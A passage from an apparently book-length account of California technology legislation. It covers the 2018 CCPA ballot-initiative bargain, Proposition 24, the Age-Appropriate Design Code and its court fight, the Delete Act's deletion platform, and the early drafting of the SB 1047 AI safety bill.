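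Mactaggart spent more than $3 million on the campaign, including about $1 million for signature-gathering firms. The founders looked for other donors and found none. Between January and May 2018 they collected 629,000 signatures, over 70% more than the 366,000 legally required, which left little doubt that the measure would qualify.

### The opposition committee and Cambridge Analytica

Early in 2018, Facebook, Google, AT&T, Comcast and Verizon each gave $200,000 to the Committee to Protect California Jobs, according to the News & Review's *Data battle*. Amazon, Microsoft, Uber, advertising associations and car industry groups also donated. The committee had raised $2.15 million by June 28, according to Ballotpedia's *California Consumer Personal Information Disclosure and Sale Initiative (2018)*.

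That was less than Mactaggart had spent, but it was only a first payment. Political consultants warned him that the committee might spend up to $100 million by November. It had hired Gale Kaufman, a consultant known for defeating Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger's ballot measures in 2005. In the one flier it had distributed, the committee called Mactaggart a multimillionaire and cited the Legislative Analyst's estimate that the measure could cost governments tens of millions of dollars a year. It left out the analyst's statement, in the same sentence, that penalties and settlements would offset some or all of the cost.

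In March 2018, while the campaign was gathering signatures, news broke that the political data firm Cambridge Analytica had misused the Facebook data of tens of millions of people. Congress held hearings, and Facebook soon withdrew from the committee opposing the measure because its opposition had become embarrassing. The scandal gave the campaign an example voters already knew, and AB 375 mentions Cambridge Analytica in its opening findings.

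The scandal explains only part of the result. When it broke, Mactaggart had been collecting signatures for two months and already had the money to finish the job. The scandal raised the measure's chances with voters and made it riskier for a well-known company to campaign against it in public. Both changes made a settlement more attractive to the companies.

### The last week of June 2018

Senator Robert Hertzberg and Assembly member Ed Chau, who chaired the Assembly's privacy committee, had been working on a replacement for the initiative. Hertzberg told IAPP that the two took the initiative's text to companies and asked what they would change and what would make them walk away. Mactaggart did not want to bargain with a group of tech companies, so he dealt with the legislators, who sent back a revised text. He and the campaign's attorney then marked what they would accept.

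The last day to withdraw the initiative was Thursday, June 28. Under the 72-hour rule for final bill texts, legislators had to finish writing the bill by Monday.

On Thursday, June 21, 2018, Chau and Hertzberg announced their bill. They put its text into AB 375, which Chau had introduced in February 2017 and had turned that summer into a bill on internet providers' use of customer data. The Senate had shelved AB 375 in September 2017. The Assembly had already passed an early version, 77 to 0, so the new text needed only a Senate vote and a single Assembly vote to agree to the changes. LegiScan's *CA AB375* (2018) lists the bill's legislative steps and votes.

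**Monday, June 25.** The secretary of state's office announced that the initiative was eligible for the ballot, based on a random sample of signatures. The Senate amended AB 375 for the last time, after a weekend of negotiations over data breach liability and other subjects. The Association of National Advertisers reported in *Sweeping New Privacy Bill on Fast Track in California State Legislature* that the bill's authors had accepted some of the industry's changes.

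On Tuesday, June 26, the Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill 5 to 0, with two members not voting. The committee's chair was Hannah-Beth Jackson, whose own financial privacy bill had died in committee in 2001. She called the vote a "Hobson's choice" because legislators would be "helpless to do anything" if the initiative passed. Bollag (2018) reported for the Associated Press that senators acknowledged the bill would need changes after it became law. By then, amending it that week would have restarted the 72-hour clock.

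On June 27, the Internet Association, whose members included Google, Amazon and Facebook, said it opposed much of the bill but would not try to stop it.

On Thursday, June 28, the Senate Appropriations Committee sent the bill to the floor 6 to 1, and the Senate passed it 36 to 0. The Assembly's rules would have delayed its vote until June 30, so members voted 54 to 22 to suspend them. They then passed the bill 73 to 0, with seven members not voting. It reached Governor Jerry Brown at 1:30 p.m., and he signed it within two hours of the Assembly vote.

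Each side had protected itself against the other backing out. Mactaggart had promised to withdraw the initiative only if Brown signed AB 375 by the deadline, according to McMeley and Mushahwar's *California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018* (2018), written for their law firm's clients. The last section of AB 375 provided that the bill would take effect only if the backers withdrew initiative 17-0039. Chris Larsen could not have made such a bargain after filing signatures in 2003.

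The withdrawal also depended on Ross, an official proponent of the initiative alongside Mactaggart. Mactaggart later said that Ross's name had gone on the filing because a multimillionaire's name would have attracted attention too soon. Ross thought the bill too weak. The three founders had agreed in writing to go through the Legislature if they could get 90% of what they wanted, and to abide by a majority vote. After a heated phone call in late June, Ross lost the vote two to one and signed the withdrawal. The California Secretary of State's *Proponents Withdraw Initiative to Establish New Consumer Privacy Rights* (2018) announced it the same day.

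### The initiative and AB 375 compared

AB 375 gave people more rights than the initiative would have, but much less power to enforce them. The table compares the law as Brown signed it (LegiScan's *Bill Text*, 2018) with descriptions of the initiative by the Legislative Analyst, reporters and the measure's backers.

| Provision | The initiative | AB 375 as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Businesses covered | $50 million in revenue, or data on 100,000 people or devices | $25 million in revenue, or data on 50,000 people, households or devices |
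| Right to see data | Categories only | Categories and the data itself |
| Who received the data | Names of the companies | Categories of companies |
| Right to delete | None | Yes, with nine exceptions |
| Opt-out | Covers sale and sharing for commercial purposes | Covers exchange for money or "other valuable consideration" |
| Children's data | Opt-in below age 13 | Opt-in below age 16 |
| Charging more for privacy | Banned | Allowed if related to the value of the data |
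| Private lawsuits | Any violation, $1,000 to $3,000 | Data breaches only, $100 to $750 |
| Public enforcement | Attorney general, local prosecutors, whistleblowers | Attorney general only, after 30 days to fix the problem |
| Later amendment | 70% of each house | Simple majority |

Companies gained the most from the change to private lawsuits. If a business kept selling the data of one million Californians who had told it to stop, and each person counted as one violation, the initiative would have exposed it to claims of at least $1,000 per person, or $1 billion in total. Under AB 375, only the attorney general could sue over the sale, and only if the business failed to correct the problem within 30 days of receiving notice.

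The law treated breaches more strictly. If a company's poor security let thieves steal the unencrypted records of one million people, those people could claim between $100 million and $750 million in total. They first had to notify the company and give it 30 days to fix the failure, if a fix was possible. They also had to notify the attorney general, who could take over the case or stop it.

Mactaggart and Ross also disagreed about the opt-out. Ross told IAPP that AB 375 used a traditional definition of selling, and that most companies share data without selling it. The definition was wider than that suggests, since it covered renting, disclosing or making data available in return for anything of value. But an advertising company could argue that a website had given it data as part of a service, with no exchange, so the opt-out still had a gap.

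The rules for amendment were the least visible difference between the initiative and AB 375, and possibly the largest. Government Technology's *Major California Privacy Legislation and Ballot Measure Race Toward Looming Deadline* reported that changing the initiative would take 70% of both houses, or 56 votes in the Assembly and 28 in the Senate. A simple majority could rewrite AB 375 the following year. A simple majority could also have changed Larsen's initiative, so Mactaggart's was the harsher threat.

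### Why the companies let it pass

The internet companies admitted that they accepted AB 375 because of a ballot initiative, whereas the banks had denied in 2003 that an initiative forced them to settle. Robert Callahan of the Internet Association said the industry would not block the bill because it prevented "the even worse ballot initiative", according to MediaPost's *Tech Companies Won't Fight California Privacy Proposal*. The California Chamber of Commerce also told Bollag that it preferred the bill.

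By not blocking AB 375, the companies avoided a campaign that might have cost $100 million and that polls suggested they would lose. They also avoided nearly all the private lawsuits that the ballot measure would have allowed. Mactaggart said every industry representative had complained about those lawsuits, though some accepted most of the rest of the measure. AB 375 would not take effect until January 1, 2020, which gave the companies 18 months and a full legislative session to seek changes by simple majority.

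Hoofnagle thought the promise of later changes also explained the unanimous vote, because legislators could support the bill while telling companies that it needed fixing. This is plausible, since 22 Assembly members voted against suspending the rules to speed up the bill, but none of them then voted against the bill itself.

Mactaggart's side also had reasons to settle. Mactaggart could not match a $100 million campaign, told Gizmodo of being "terrified" by the prospect of personal attacks, and later told the Senate that a certain law was better than the risk of an election. The bill also gave consumers rights that the ballot measure lacked, such as deletion and access to the data itself. It raised the age for opt-in consent, which gave children's privacy advocates a reason to support it, and Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that campaigns on children's use of media, co-sponsored it.

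The bargaining model described earlier would predict this sort of compromise. Consumer Watchdog's *Privacy Bill's Progress in California Senate is Victory for Consumers* said the initiative had "provided the leverage". The group, under the name Foundation for Taxpayer and Consumer Rights, had called the 2003 deal half a loaf. It welcomed AB 375 while accepting that the bill might be weaker than the initiative.

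### Seven days

Companies that had decided not to block the bill still objected to how legislators passed it. A Google spokeswoman told The Hill, in remarks that Fortune (2018) reprinted, that the law "came together under extreme time pressure" and imposed sweeping duties on thousands of businesses. Callahan complained of an unprecedented lack of debate. Some legislators went further, including Assembly member Jim Wood, who during the floor debate compared the week's bargaining to extortion, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Negotiating and name-calling as California lawmakers head off ballot battles*.

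Hertzberg replied that the talks had taken months and that only the public part was short. Hoofnagle agreed, and suggested that much of the criticism came from Washington lawyers who had not paid attention and resented being left out of the talks. Mactaggart's account only partly supports this. The campaign had been in contact with legislators earlier, but he told the Los Angeles Times that negotiations did not really take off until the last two weeks. Even if the months of preparation were thorough, the public and most legislators had seven days to read the text, and only three to read its final version.

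The CCPA had obvious drafting errors. One clause let a business charge different prices if the difference reflected the value that a consumer's data provided "to the consumer", when the drafters had meant the value to the business. Mactaggart blamed a typing error in the Legislative Counsel's office and said that industry and privacy groups had both agreed to correct it. The Legislature did so in 2019.

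Mactaggart's broader defense was that industry already had strong influence in the Capitol, and a rich individual with signatures could balance it. Industries used the same method in two other deals that week. The soda industry had spent more than $7 million collecting signatures for an initiative that would have made all local taxes harder to pass. It withdrew the measure when legislators banned new local soda taxes for 12 years. Public health groups learned of that deal only when the text appeared. Paint manufacturers got less from their deal. They withdrew an initiative that would have let them escape the cost of cleaning up lead paint, and in exchange legislators shelved three bills that would have penalized them.

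### The amendments of 2018 and 2019

Ross had warned that the campaign would lose its "hammer" once it withdrew the initiative. Within six weeks of the withdrawal, more than 30 business groups asked for immediate changes to the law. Their letter of August 6, 2018, *Business Community Requests to Be Included in AB 375 Clean-Up Legislation*, first thanked Senator Bill Dodd, a joint author of AB 375, for keeping the initiative off the ballot.

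Dodd's SB 1121, which Brown signed on September 23, amended the law. TrustArc's *California Consumer Privacy Act*, an edition of the law that marks each change, shows that most were modest. The bill gave the attorney general until July 2020 to write regulations and delayed enforcement by up to six months. It widened the exemptions for medical and financial data, including data covered by the financial privacy law of 2003. It also let people sue over breaches without first notifying the attorney general. Mactaggart told the Senate that the technology industry had sought much larger cuts and that a coalition had persuaded legislators to refuse them.

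In 2019 privacy advocates tried to win back some of what the campaign had conceded. SB 561, which Jackson carried with the support of Attorney General Xavier Becerra, would have let people sue over any violation of the law and ended the 30-day grace period. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill, but members had strong reservations about the lawsuits and suggested a narrower alternative. The Senate Appropriations Committee held the bill in May, and it went no further.

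A second bill, AB 1760 by Assembly member Buffy Wicks, would have replaced the opt-out with opt-in consent for people of any age and covered sharing as well as sale, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *AB 1760 (Wicks)* (2019). Wicks withdrew it before its April 23 hearing for lack of votes. At that hearing, the committee advanced five bills that privacy groups opposed. EFF accused the committee of capitulating to industry and said Chau, who chaired it and wrote the CCPA, would not defend the law. One of the five, AB 25, was Chau's bill to exclude data that companies collect about their employees.

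The Senate was less favorable to business. *California Senate Committee Blesses Majority of CCPA Amendments* (Hutnik and Schneider, 2019) reports that seven amendments had passed the Senate Judiciary Committee by July, but that the committee had changed the five most important. AB 25 became a one-year exemption that still let employees sue over data breaches. A bill to protect store loyalty programs from the rules on price differences never got a final vote. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bills that passed in October.

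The law came through its first full session with some narrow new exemptions, and its main rights took effect on schedule. Ross was right that the campaign could no longer force legislators to strengthen it. The prediction that lobbyists would severely weaken it was too pessimistic, though Mactaggart's ability to pay for another initiative may be part of the reason. Mactaggart announced one in September 2019, as the session was ending.

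### Proposition 24

Mactaggart's second initiative, the California Privacy Rights Act, went before voters in November 2020 as Proposition 24. It needed 623,212 valid signatures, and the campaign turned in more than 900,000. Mactaggart had withdrawn his first initiative in a deal with the Legislature, but he kept this one on the ballot. Supporters raised more than $5 million, nearly all of it from Mactaggart, while opponents raised less than $100,000. Voters approved the measure by 56% to 44%, or about 9.4 million votes to 7.3 million.

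No large company paid for a campaign against Proposition 24. One reason may be that it left the limits on private lawsuits almost unchanged, so companies had less to fear from it than from the 2018 measure, which would have allowed lawsuits over every violation. Several companies also had a more urgent fight on the same ballot over whether app-based drivers were employees, on which Uber, Lyft and others spent about $200 million.

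Proposition 24 filled several gaps in the CCPA. It extended the opt-out to sharing data for advertising that follows people between sites, which addressed Ross's complaint about the definition of sale. It gave people the right to correct their records and to limit the use of sensitive information such as their health, race and precise location. It also removed businesses' guaranteed 30 days to fix a violation. But it raised the threshold for covered businesses from 50,000 people or households to 100,000, and it postponed most rights for employees until 2023.

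Privacy groups split over Proposition 24. Consumer Watchdog and Common Sense Media supported the measure because it would strengthen the CCPA and protect it from the Legislature. The ACLU's California affiliates and the Consumer Federation of California opposed it, objecting that it still let companies charge people for keeping their data private and left people to opt out of sales one business at a time. EFF took neither side because it found both improvements and losses in the text. Ross campaigned against the measure.

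The division arose partly from how the text was written. In 2018 the campaign needed legislators and consumer groups to accept a bargain, but in 2020 it needed only signatures and votes. Mactaggart consulted privacy groups but did not have to satisfy them. Groups that wanted a broader right to sue had no way to add one, and they could not raise enough money for a serious campaign against the measure.

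### The agency and the limit on amendments

The measure created the California Privacy Protection Agency to write and enforce privacy rules, with at least $10 million a year from the state budget. The governor appoints the chair and one other member of its five-member board, and the attorney general, the Senate Rules Committee and the Assembly speaker each appoint one, according to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee in 2024. Soltani, the technologist who had helped with the 2018 initiative, became the agency's first executive director. The attorney general, the only state enforcer under AB 375, can still sue.

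Proposition 24 allows the Legislature to amend the law by majority vote, but only in ways that are consistent with and further its purpose of protecting privacy. This is easier to satisfy than the first initiative's 70% vote requirement, but it also limits what an amendment may do, and a court would have to decide whether a particular amendment complied. Business groups that could have weakened the CCPA with a simple majority in 2019 would now face a lawsuit even if they had the votes.

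The limit does not bind Congress. A 2022 federal privacy bill would have overridden much of California's law, but it stalled after California officials and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi objected. Mactaggart had warned IAPP in 2018 of possible "whitewash legislation" from Washington that would replace the state law.

Opponents of stronger rules have also used Proposition 24 in their arguments. In 2024 AB 3048 would have required web browsers and phone operating systems to offer a setting that tells every site not to sell a user's data. The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition letter against it that began by invoking Proposition 24, according to Consumer Reports' *California Business Groups Want It To Be Hard To Use Your Privacy*. The bill would have made an existing right easier to use, so it did not obviously conflict with the measure's text. Newsom vetoed it. That year he also vetoed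 AB 1949, which would have barred companies from collecting the data of anyone under 18 without consent, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1949 (Wicks)* (2024).

The browser setting returned in 2025 in AB 566, an ordinary bill that required browsers to provide it but left out phone operating systems. The Chamber again called it an onerous mandate. The Markup's *Google wasn't against this privacy bill officially* (2025) reported that Google had organized opposition behind the scenes while taking no public position. Newsom signed the bill that October, six years after Mactaggart told senators that such a setting was one of the most central parts of the CCPA because people would need to choose only once.

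## 2021 to 2023: two sponsored laws won without a ballot measure

Few sponsors can spend millions of dollars on signatures, as Mactaggart did, but in 2022 and 2023 nonprofits won two major technology laws over the industry's objections without a ballot initiative they could offer to withdraw. The California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act, AB 2273, regulates online services that children are likely to use. The Delete Act, SB 362, lets Californians tell every registered data broker to delete their records with one request. Newsom signed both, but NetChoice, a trade association of online businesses, persuaded a court to block the design code before it took effect.

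### A British code becomes a California bill

The idea for AB 2273 came from Britain's Age Appropriate Design Code, a set of 15 standards for services that use children's data. The British law that adopted the European Union's data protection rules required the national privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner, to set these standards. The code's architect, Baroness Beeban Kidron, founded the British children's charity 5Rights Foundation. 5Rights wrote the California bill and led the campaign for it, according to *A Closer Look at the California Age-Appropriate Design Code Act* by the technology entrepreneur Kemp (2022). Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Guts California's Kids Code Once Again*, which is critical of the law, calls it "somewhat troubling" that a British baroness drafted the bill.

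Assembly member Buffy Wicks, an Oakland Democrat, introduced it in February 2022 with a Republican joint author, Jordan Cunningham of San Luis Obispo County. Cottie Petrie-Norris, another Democrat, joined them later.

The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) protects children under 13. It applies to services aimed at children and to companies that actually know a user is a child, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. AB 2273 covered everyone under 18 and any service "likely to be accessed by children". A business had to estimate its users' ages or give all of them the protections meant for children. It also had to set strong privacy settings by default, limit the data it collected, and assess the risks to children in writing before launching a new product.

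The British code helped the sponsor answer the objection that the bill's requirements were impractical. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2273 (Wicks)* (2022) quotes the advocacy group Oakland Privacy's list of changes that companies had made in response to the code. For example, Instagram had stopped unknown adults from messaging minors, and TikTok had made accounts private by default. The online gaming platform Roblox had extended many of the British protections to users worldwide and supported the bill.

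The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, replied that the bill copied Britain's standards without its regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, which publishes detailed guidance and lets companies fix mistakes before it fines them. AB 2273, they said, would put "industry best practices" straight into statute. They also argued that two parents in one household could disagree about a child's "best interests", which the bill told companies to consider. Committee staff partly agreed, and warned that a court would struggle to tell when a business had broken such a rule. Wicks moved the general duty to consider children's best interests into the bill's statement of findings, but the phrase stayed in the exceptions to several specific rules. For instance, a company could collect more of a child's data than it needed if it showed a compelling reason why this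 was in children's best interests.

### A unanimous vote

Common Sense Media, which had co-sponsored the CCPA, joined 5Rights as a sponsor. By late August the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 2273* (2022) listed nearly 50 supporters, including Attorney General Rob Bonta, the state's pediatricians and a teachers' union, and only five opponents, all trade associations. EFF was not on the August list. It had opposed the April version unless Wicks amended it, because it expected companies to demand personal data from every user to check ages.

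Technology companies spent hundreds of thousands of dollars lobbying on the bill, according to KTVZ's *California Gov. Newsom signs landmark legislation aimed at boosting children's safety online*. Companies had raised far more against Mactaggart's first initiative. Technology trade groups asked for COPPA's narrower definitions, which cover only children under 13 and services directed at them, but got neither. They had more success with the final amendments, on August 22, which exempted some services and expanded the right to fix a violation before the attorney general could sue, with a grace period of 90 days.

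The bill passed the Assembly 72 to 0 in May, and no senator voted against it on the floor in August. Newsom, who had personal as well as political reasons to sign it, did so on September 15. His wife, Jennifer Siebel Newsom, had co-founded the California Partners Project (2022), which works on children's use of technology and applauded the signing. In the Office of Governor Newsom's *Governor Newsom Signs First-in-Nation Bill Protecting Children's Online Data and Privacy* (2022), he mentioned being a father of four and thanked the tech industry, members of which had opposed the bill, for "pushing these protections".

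### NetChoice v. Bonta

NetChoice, whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Netflix, was not among the opponents listed in August, but it sued in December 2022, 18 months before the law's start date. It argued mainly that the law restricted speech in violation of the First Amendment.

In September 2023 a federal district judge, Beth Labson Freeman, blocked the whole law while the case continued. The Ninth Circuit reversed most of that order in August 2024. It kept the block on the written risk assessments, which required businesses to judge whether children might see harmful material and to reduce that risk. It told Freeman to reconsider the rest under a new Supreme Court decision, *Moody v. NetChoice*. Under *Moody*, anyone challenging a law in all its uses must show what the law covers and that a substantial share of those uses is unconstitutional.

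Freeman blocked the entire law again in March 2025, partly because the appeals court had blocked its 90-day grace period, a concession to business, along with the risk assessments. She concluded that the rest of the law could not stand without the grace period.

The Ninth Circuit disagreed on March 12, 2026. Smith (2026), in *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta*, wrote for the panel that NetChoice had not shown enough about the law's full range of uses to block all of it. The panel kept the block on the limits on children's data and on "dark patterns", designs that steer users into choices they might not otherwise make, because it found these rules too vague. It rejected California's comparison to the "best interests" standard that family courts apply every day, reasoning that a family judge studies one child's circumstances, while a company would have to predict what is best for children as a group.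 Committee staff had raised much the same difficulty four years earlier.

NetChoice called the ruling a major victory because five of the six provisions it had challenged remained blocked. *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Cooley, lists several duties that California could now enforce. Both accounts are accurate because NetChoice's count leaves out rules, such as the privacy defaults, that it had challenged only as part of its case against the whole law. Another law firm, Holland & Knight (2026), cautioned that the law might still go unenforced for some time, because the state had agreed to delay enforcement when NetChoice previously renewed its challenge.

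### The 2026 replacement

Wicks responded with AB 2246, which began in February 2026 as a placeholder about cannabis extracts and by April contained a rewritten design code. This time Children Now sponsored the bill, and Common Sense Media was among the supporters. The table compares the 2022 act with the replacement, using the text published by CalMatters (2026).

| 2022 act | After the March 2026 ruling | 2026 replacement |
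|---|---|---|
| Written risk assessments | Blocked | Omitted |
| Limits on profiling and data use, with "best interests" exceptions | Blocked | Kept, with more specific exceptions |
| Ban on dark patterns | Blocked | Kept, without the clause on harm to well-being |
| Age estimation, or child-level protection for everyone | Enforceable while the case continues | Kept, using age signals from operating systems and app stores |
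| High-privacy defaults | Enforceable while the case continues | Kept |
| 90-day grace period | Blocked | Omitted |

According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2246 (Wicks)* (2026), the Chamber, TechNet and a third trade group objected that the spring version would create a second law alongside the 2022 act. They also said that its default ban on profiling children could disable the filters that keep harmful material away from teenagers, and that its ban on using data in ways that cause an "average child" mental distress was vague. Later amendments repealed the 2022 act outright and allowed profiling that a service needs in order to work or to keep children safe.

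The final bill was tougher in other ways. It doubled the maximum penalties, to $5,000 per child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and let public prosecutors other than the attorney general sue. It also requires companies to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms, including severe and foreseeable psychological harm to a "reasonable child". Courts are used to applying reasonableness standards, but a company still has to predict how its product will affect children in general, so this duty may face another vagueness challenge.

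The Senate passed AB 2246 by 39 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *CA AB2246* (2026), and it became law on September 10. AB 2273 had gone from introduction to signature in only seven months. Four years later, legislators were repealing it, with its central provisions still blocked. But at least a dozen other states adopted versions of it, according to Deb (2026), writing for the Omidyar Network, a philanthropy that supported both bills. Those laws may also be open to challenge, since some use the terms that the Ninth Circuit found vague.

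### The Delete Act

A data broker sells information about people it has no direct dealings with. The CCPA let Californians make a business delete only the data it had collected from them, so it did little about brokers. California already required brokers to register, but anyone who wanted to be removed from the brokers' files would have had to visit 486 websites, Senator Josh Becker said in Audacy's *CA 'Delete Act' to protect online data gains ground, key agency endorsement*.

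Becker was the author of SB 362, but the proposal came from Tom Kemp, the entrepreneur who had analyzed AB 2273. In *Introducing the California Delete Act* (2023), Kemp describes drafting it with Emory Roane of the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, a nonprofit that had also been part of Larsen's campaign in 2003. They based the text on bipartisan proposals in Congress and compared the idea to the federal Do Not Call list, which had more than 240 million registrations.

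Legislative analyses name the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse as the only sponsor. EFF, which supported the bill, also lists Mactaggart's group, Californians for Consumer Privacy. As with SB 178, the official record of sponsors may be incomplete. Mactaggart's involvement could have reminded legislators that his group could pay for another initiative, but the sponsors publicly argued for the bill on its merits.

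The supporters included more than two dozen nonprofits, among them Planned Parenthood's California affiliates and several legal aid groups. The California Privacy Protection Agency, which would run the deletion system, also endorsed the bill. The Consumer Data Industry Association's *Fifteen Reasons SB 362 Will Harm California* (2023) argued that the CCPA had no gaps to fill and that deleting brokers' data would help identity thieves, because companies use that data to check customers' identities. The fraud argument was the stronger of the two, because the CCPA's deletion right did little about brokers. Retailers complained to the California Globe that the bill left out social media platforms and search engines, which collect vast amounts of data themselves.

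The Senate passed the bill 32 to 8 in the spring, with every Republican opposed. Adweek's *Ad Trade Bodies Campaign Against California Delete Act* reported a joint letter from advertising groups only after the bill had reached an Assembly committee. By then, opponents could still win changes but were unlikely to stop it. One committee amendment let people exempt particular brokers from a deletion request or withdraw it, which partly addressed the retailers' other complaint, that consumers would lose the power to choose. Another removed the attorney general's enforcement role, leaving the privacy agency as the only enforcer. The Assembly added more exemptions and passed the bill 52 to 14 on September 13, 2023, according to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 362* (2023). The Senate approved the changes the next day, the last of the session.

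Newsom signed SB 362 on October 10. *California Just Passed SB 362*, a commentary written before the signing, reported that observers expected him to sign because privacy was important in the state and because brokers were selling data on reproductive health care. Those sales had become more sensitive after the U.S. Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022. A veto would also have gone against the state's own privacy agency, which wanted the bill.

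### How the deletion system has worked

The agency, now known as CalPrivacy, opened its Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP) on January 1, 2026. The platform received 18,000 requests in the first 48 hours and more than 242,000 by late February, White reported in *CalPrivacy unpacks DROP updates on consumer participation, upcoming enforcement*. By late August more than 500,000 people had registered, or about one Californian in 80.

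Brokers did not have to act on these requests until August 1, 2026. Since then they have had to check the platform at least every 45 days and delete any matching records. CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026) explains that the platform converts personal details into hashes, codes that a computer can easily produce from a name or email address but cannot easily reverse. A broker compares these hashes with hashes of its own records. This keeps people's details from brokers that do not already have them, but a broker may miss someone who registered with an email address that is not in its files. Adding more details, such as a vehicle identification number, improves the chances of a match.

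MLex's *Over 500,000 Californians seek to delete personal information from data brokers* (2026) reported that Becker declared in late August that the law was "working exactly as intended". This was premature because the first 45-day period had not ended. Consumer registrations measure how many people want their data deleted, but the agency's planned review of brokers' first 90 days should show more about how much data they deleted. Frankfurt Kurnit's *DROP Is Now Live* (2026) noted that the agency's enforcement before August had focused on brokers that failed to register.

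The first compulsory deletions under the Delete Act came almost three years after it was signed, as planned. The act is also easier to follow than the design code, because a broker only has to find and delete a record, while the design code requires businesses to decide what is good for children.

### What took the place of a ballot threat

Neither set of sponsors had leverage comparable to Mactaggart's in 2018, so they had to make their bills easy to support. The British code made AB 2273 much easier to support, because companies that had already changed their products for British children could hardly call the changes impossible. Britain's experience did not show what American courts would allow, however. The Delete Act had no working foreign model, and the congressional bills it borrowed from had not become law.

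Nobody voted against AB 2273 on either floor, probably in part because it concerned children. That subject did not guarantee a signature, though. In 2024 Newsom vetoed AB 1949, Wicks's bill on collecting minors' data.

The opposition to AB 2273 was also weaker than the law's later history would suggest. Online companies could still try to defeat the law in court, with less political risk than fighting a children's bill in public. This may be why their trade groups bargained over definitions and grace periods in the Legislature. If so, the unanimous vote is poor evidence that the industry had accepted the law.

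Narrow scope could explain the passage of only the Delete Act, which covers about 600 businesses and leaves out the best-known technology companies. Even there, it was not enough by itself, since a more modest bill that Becker proposed in 2022 died in committee, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California could make it easier to scrub your personal data* (2023). That bill would have required data brokers to disclose more when they registered. The 2023 bill required much more of brokers, but it offered voters something they could use and had the privacy agency's backing.

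Both laws also left out a right for individuals to sue, which companies had resisted most in 2018. Only the attorney general could enforce AB 2273, and only the privacy agency can enforce the Delete Act.

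## 2023 to August 2024: how SB 1047 was drafted and passed

In September 2023, a month before Newsom signed the Delete Act, Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco published SB 294, an AI bill that could not pass that year. It was an "intent bill", an outline that a legislator publishes to collect comments before writing the full text. According to *Senator Wiener Introduces Safety Framework in Artificial Intelligence Legislation*, from his office, companies training the most advanced AI models would have to test them for dangers, tell the state how they would respond to warning signs, and be liable for damage they should have foreseen. Cloud computing companies would have to check the identity of customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model. The state would also build CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and small developers.

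The outline tied these duties to the computing power used in training but did not specify an amount. It also did not define a "frontier" model, as the law firm Akin Gump's *California Senate Bill 294* (2023) pointed out. On February 7, 2024, Wiener introduced SB 1047, which filled both gaps. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (CAIS Action Fund), Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action.

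### Who wrote the bill

Wiener was interested in the subject before the sponsors joined. The New York Times traced the idea to "A.I. salons" in San Francisco, where researchers, entrepreneurs and activists discussed the technology's future. Scott Alexander quotes that report in Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 Our Side of the Story*, a supporter's account based on anonymous sources. He adds that one of his own ex-girlfriends had explained AI risk to the senator. For SB 294, Wiener's office also consulted the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to keep AI systems under control.

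Nathan Calvin, the CAIS Action Fund's senior policy counsel, said in an August 2024 interview with the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that after publishing the intent bill, Wiener looked for organizations to help turn it into detailed legislation and contacted the three groups. Calvin said they worked on putting "additional technical meat on the bones". He said some legislators defer to outside groups, but Wiener was "very deeply in the details" and wanted to understand and agree with the approach.

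Critics attributed more of the bill to the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) and its director, Dan Hendrycks. *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, a hostile article in the technology publication Pirate Wires, claimed that they drafted the bill "in all but name". It quoted Calvin as saying that CAIS set up the Action Fund after inquiries from policymakers, including Wiener, so that it could do more direct policy work. The quotation confirms that Wiener's interest helped create the sponsor, but it doesn't establish who wrote the bill.

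The documents show roughly who contributed what. SB 294, which Calvin said came out before the sponsors joined, already included testing, liability, customer checks and the public cluster. The computing threshold in SB 1047 matches the one in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers of very large models to report to the federal government. Calvin said the bill's main categories of danger also followed the order. These were weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI systems that escape human control. The sponsors therefore mainly contributed the provisions that connected these parts, such as the definitions and the steps a developer had to follow, which account for more of a bill's wording than of its ideas.

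There is less evidence of Hendrycks's personal role than of the Action Fund's. Alexander, who admires Hendrycks, only imagines that CAIS "provided some much-needed technical expertise". Pirate Wires alleged in *California’s Controversial AI Bill* that Hendrycks had a conflict of interest as co-founder of Gray Swan, an AI safety company. He responded by giving up equity that Alexander valued at about $20 million.

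Alexander also credits Economic Security with the idea for CalCompute and suggests that someone made a deal to combine its wish list with the safety groups'. But SB 294 already included CalCompute, which Wiener's office said at the time built on a Stanford proposal for a national research cloud. Either Economic Security was advising Wiener earlier than Calvin's account implies, or this part of Alexander's story is wrong.

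Other people wrote parts of the bill as it moved through the legislature. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee, working with Wiener and others, supplied a new definition of artificial intelligence that they hoped to use across dozens of AI bills. Their analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), also lists changes that outside groups requested, some of which appeared in later versions.

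### The CAIS Action Fund as sponsor

CAIS was best known for publishing a one-sentence statement in 2023 that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the most cited researchers in the field, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to Pirate Wires, CAIS had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to the effective altruism movement.

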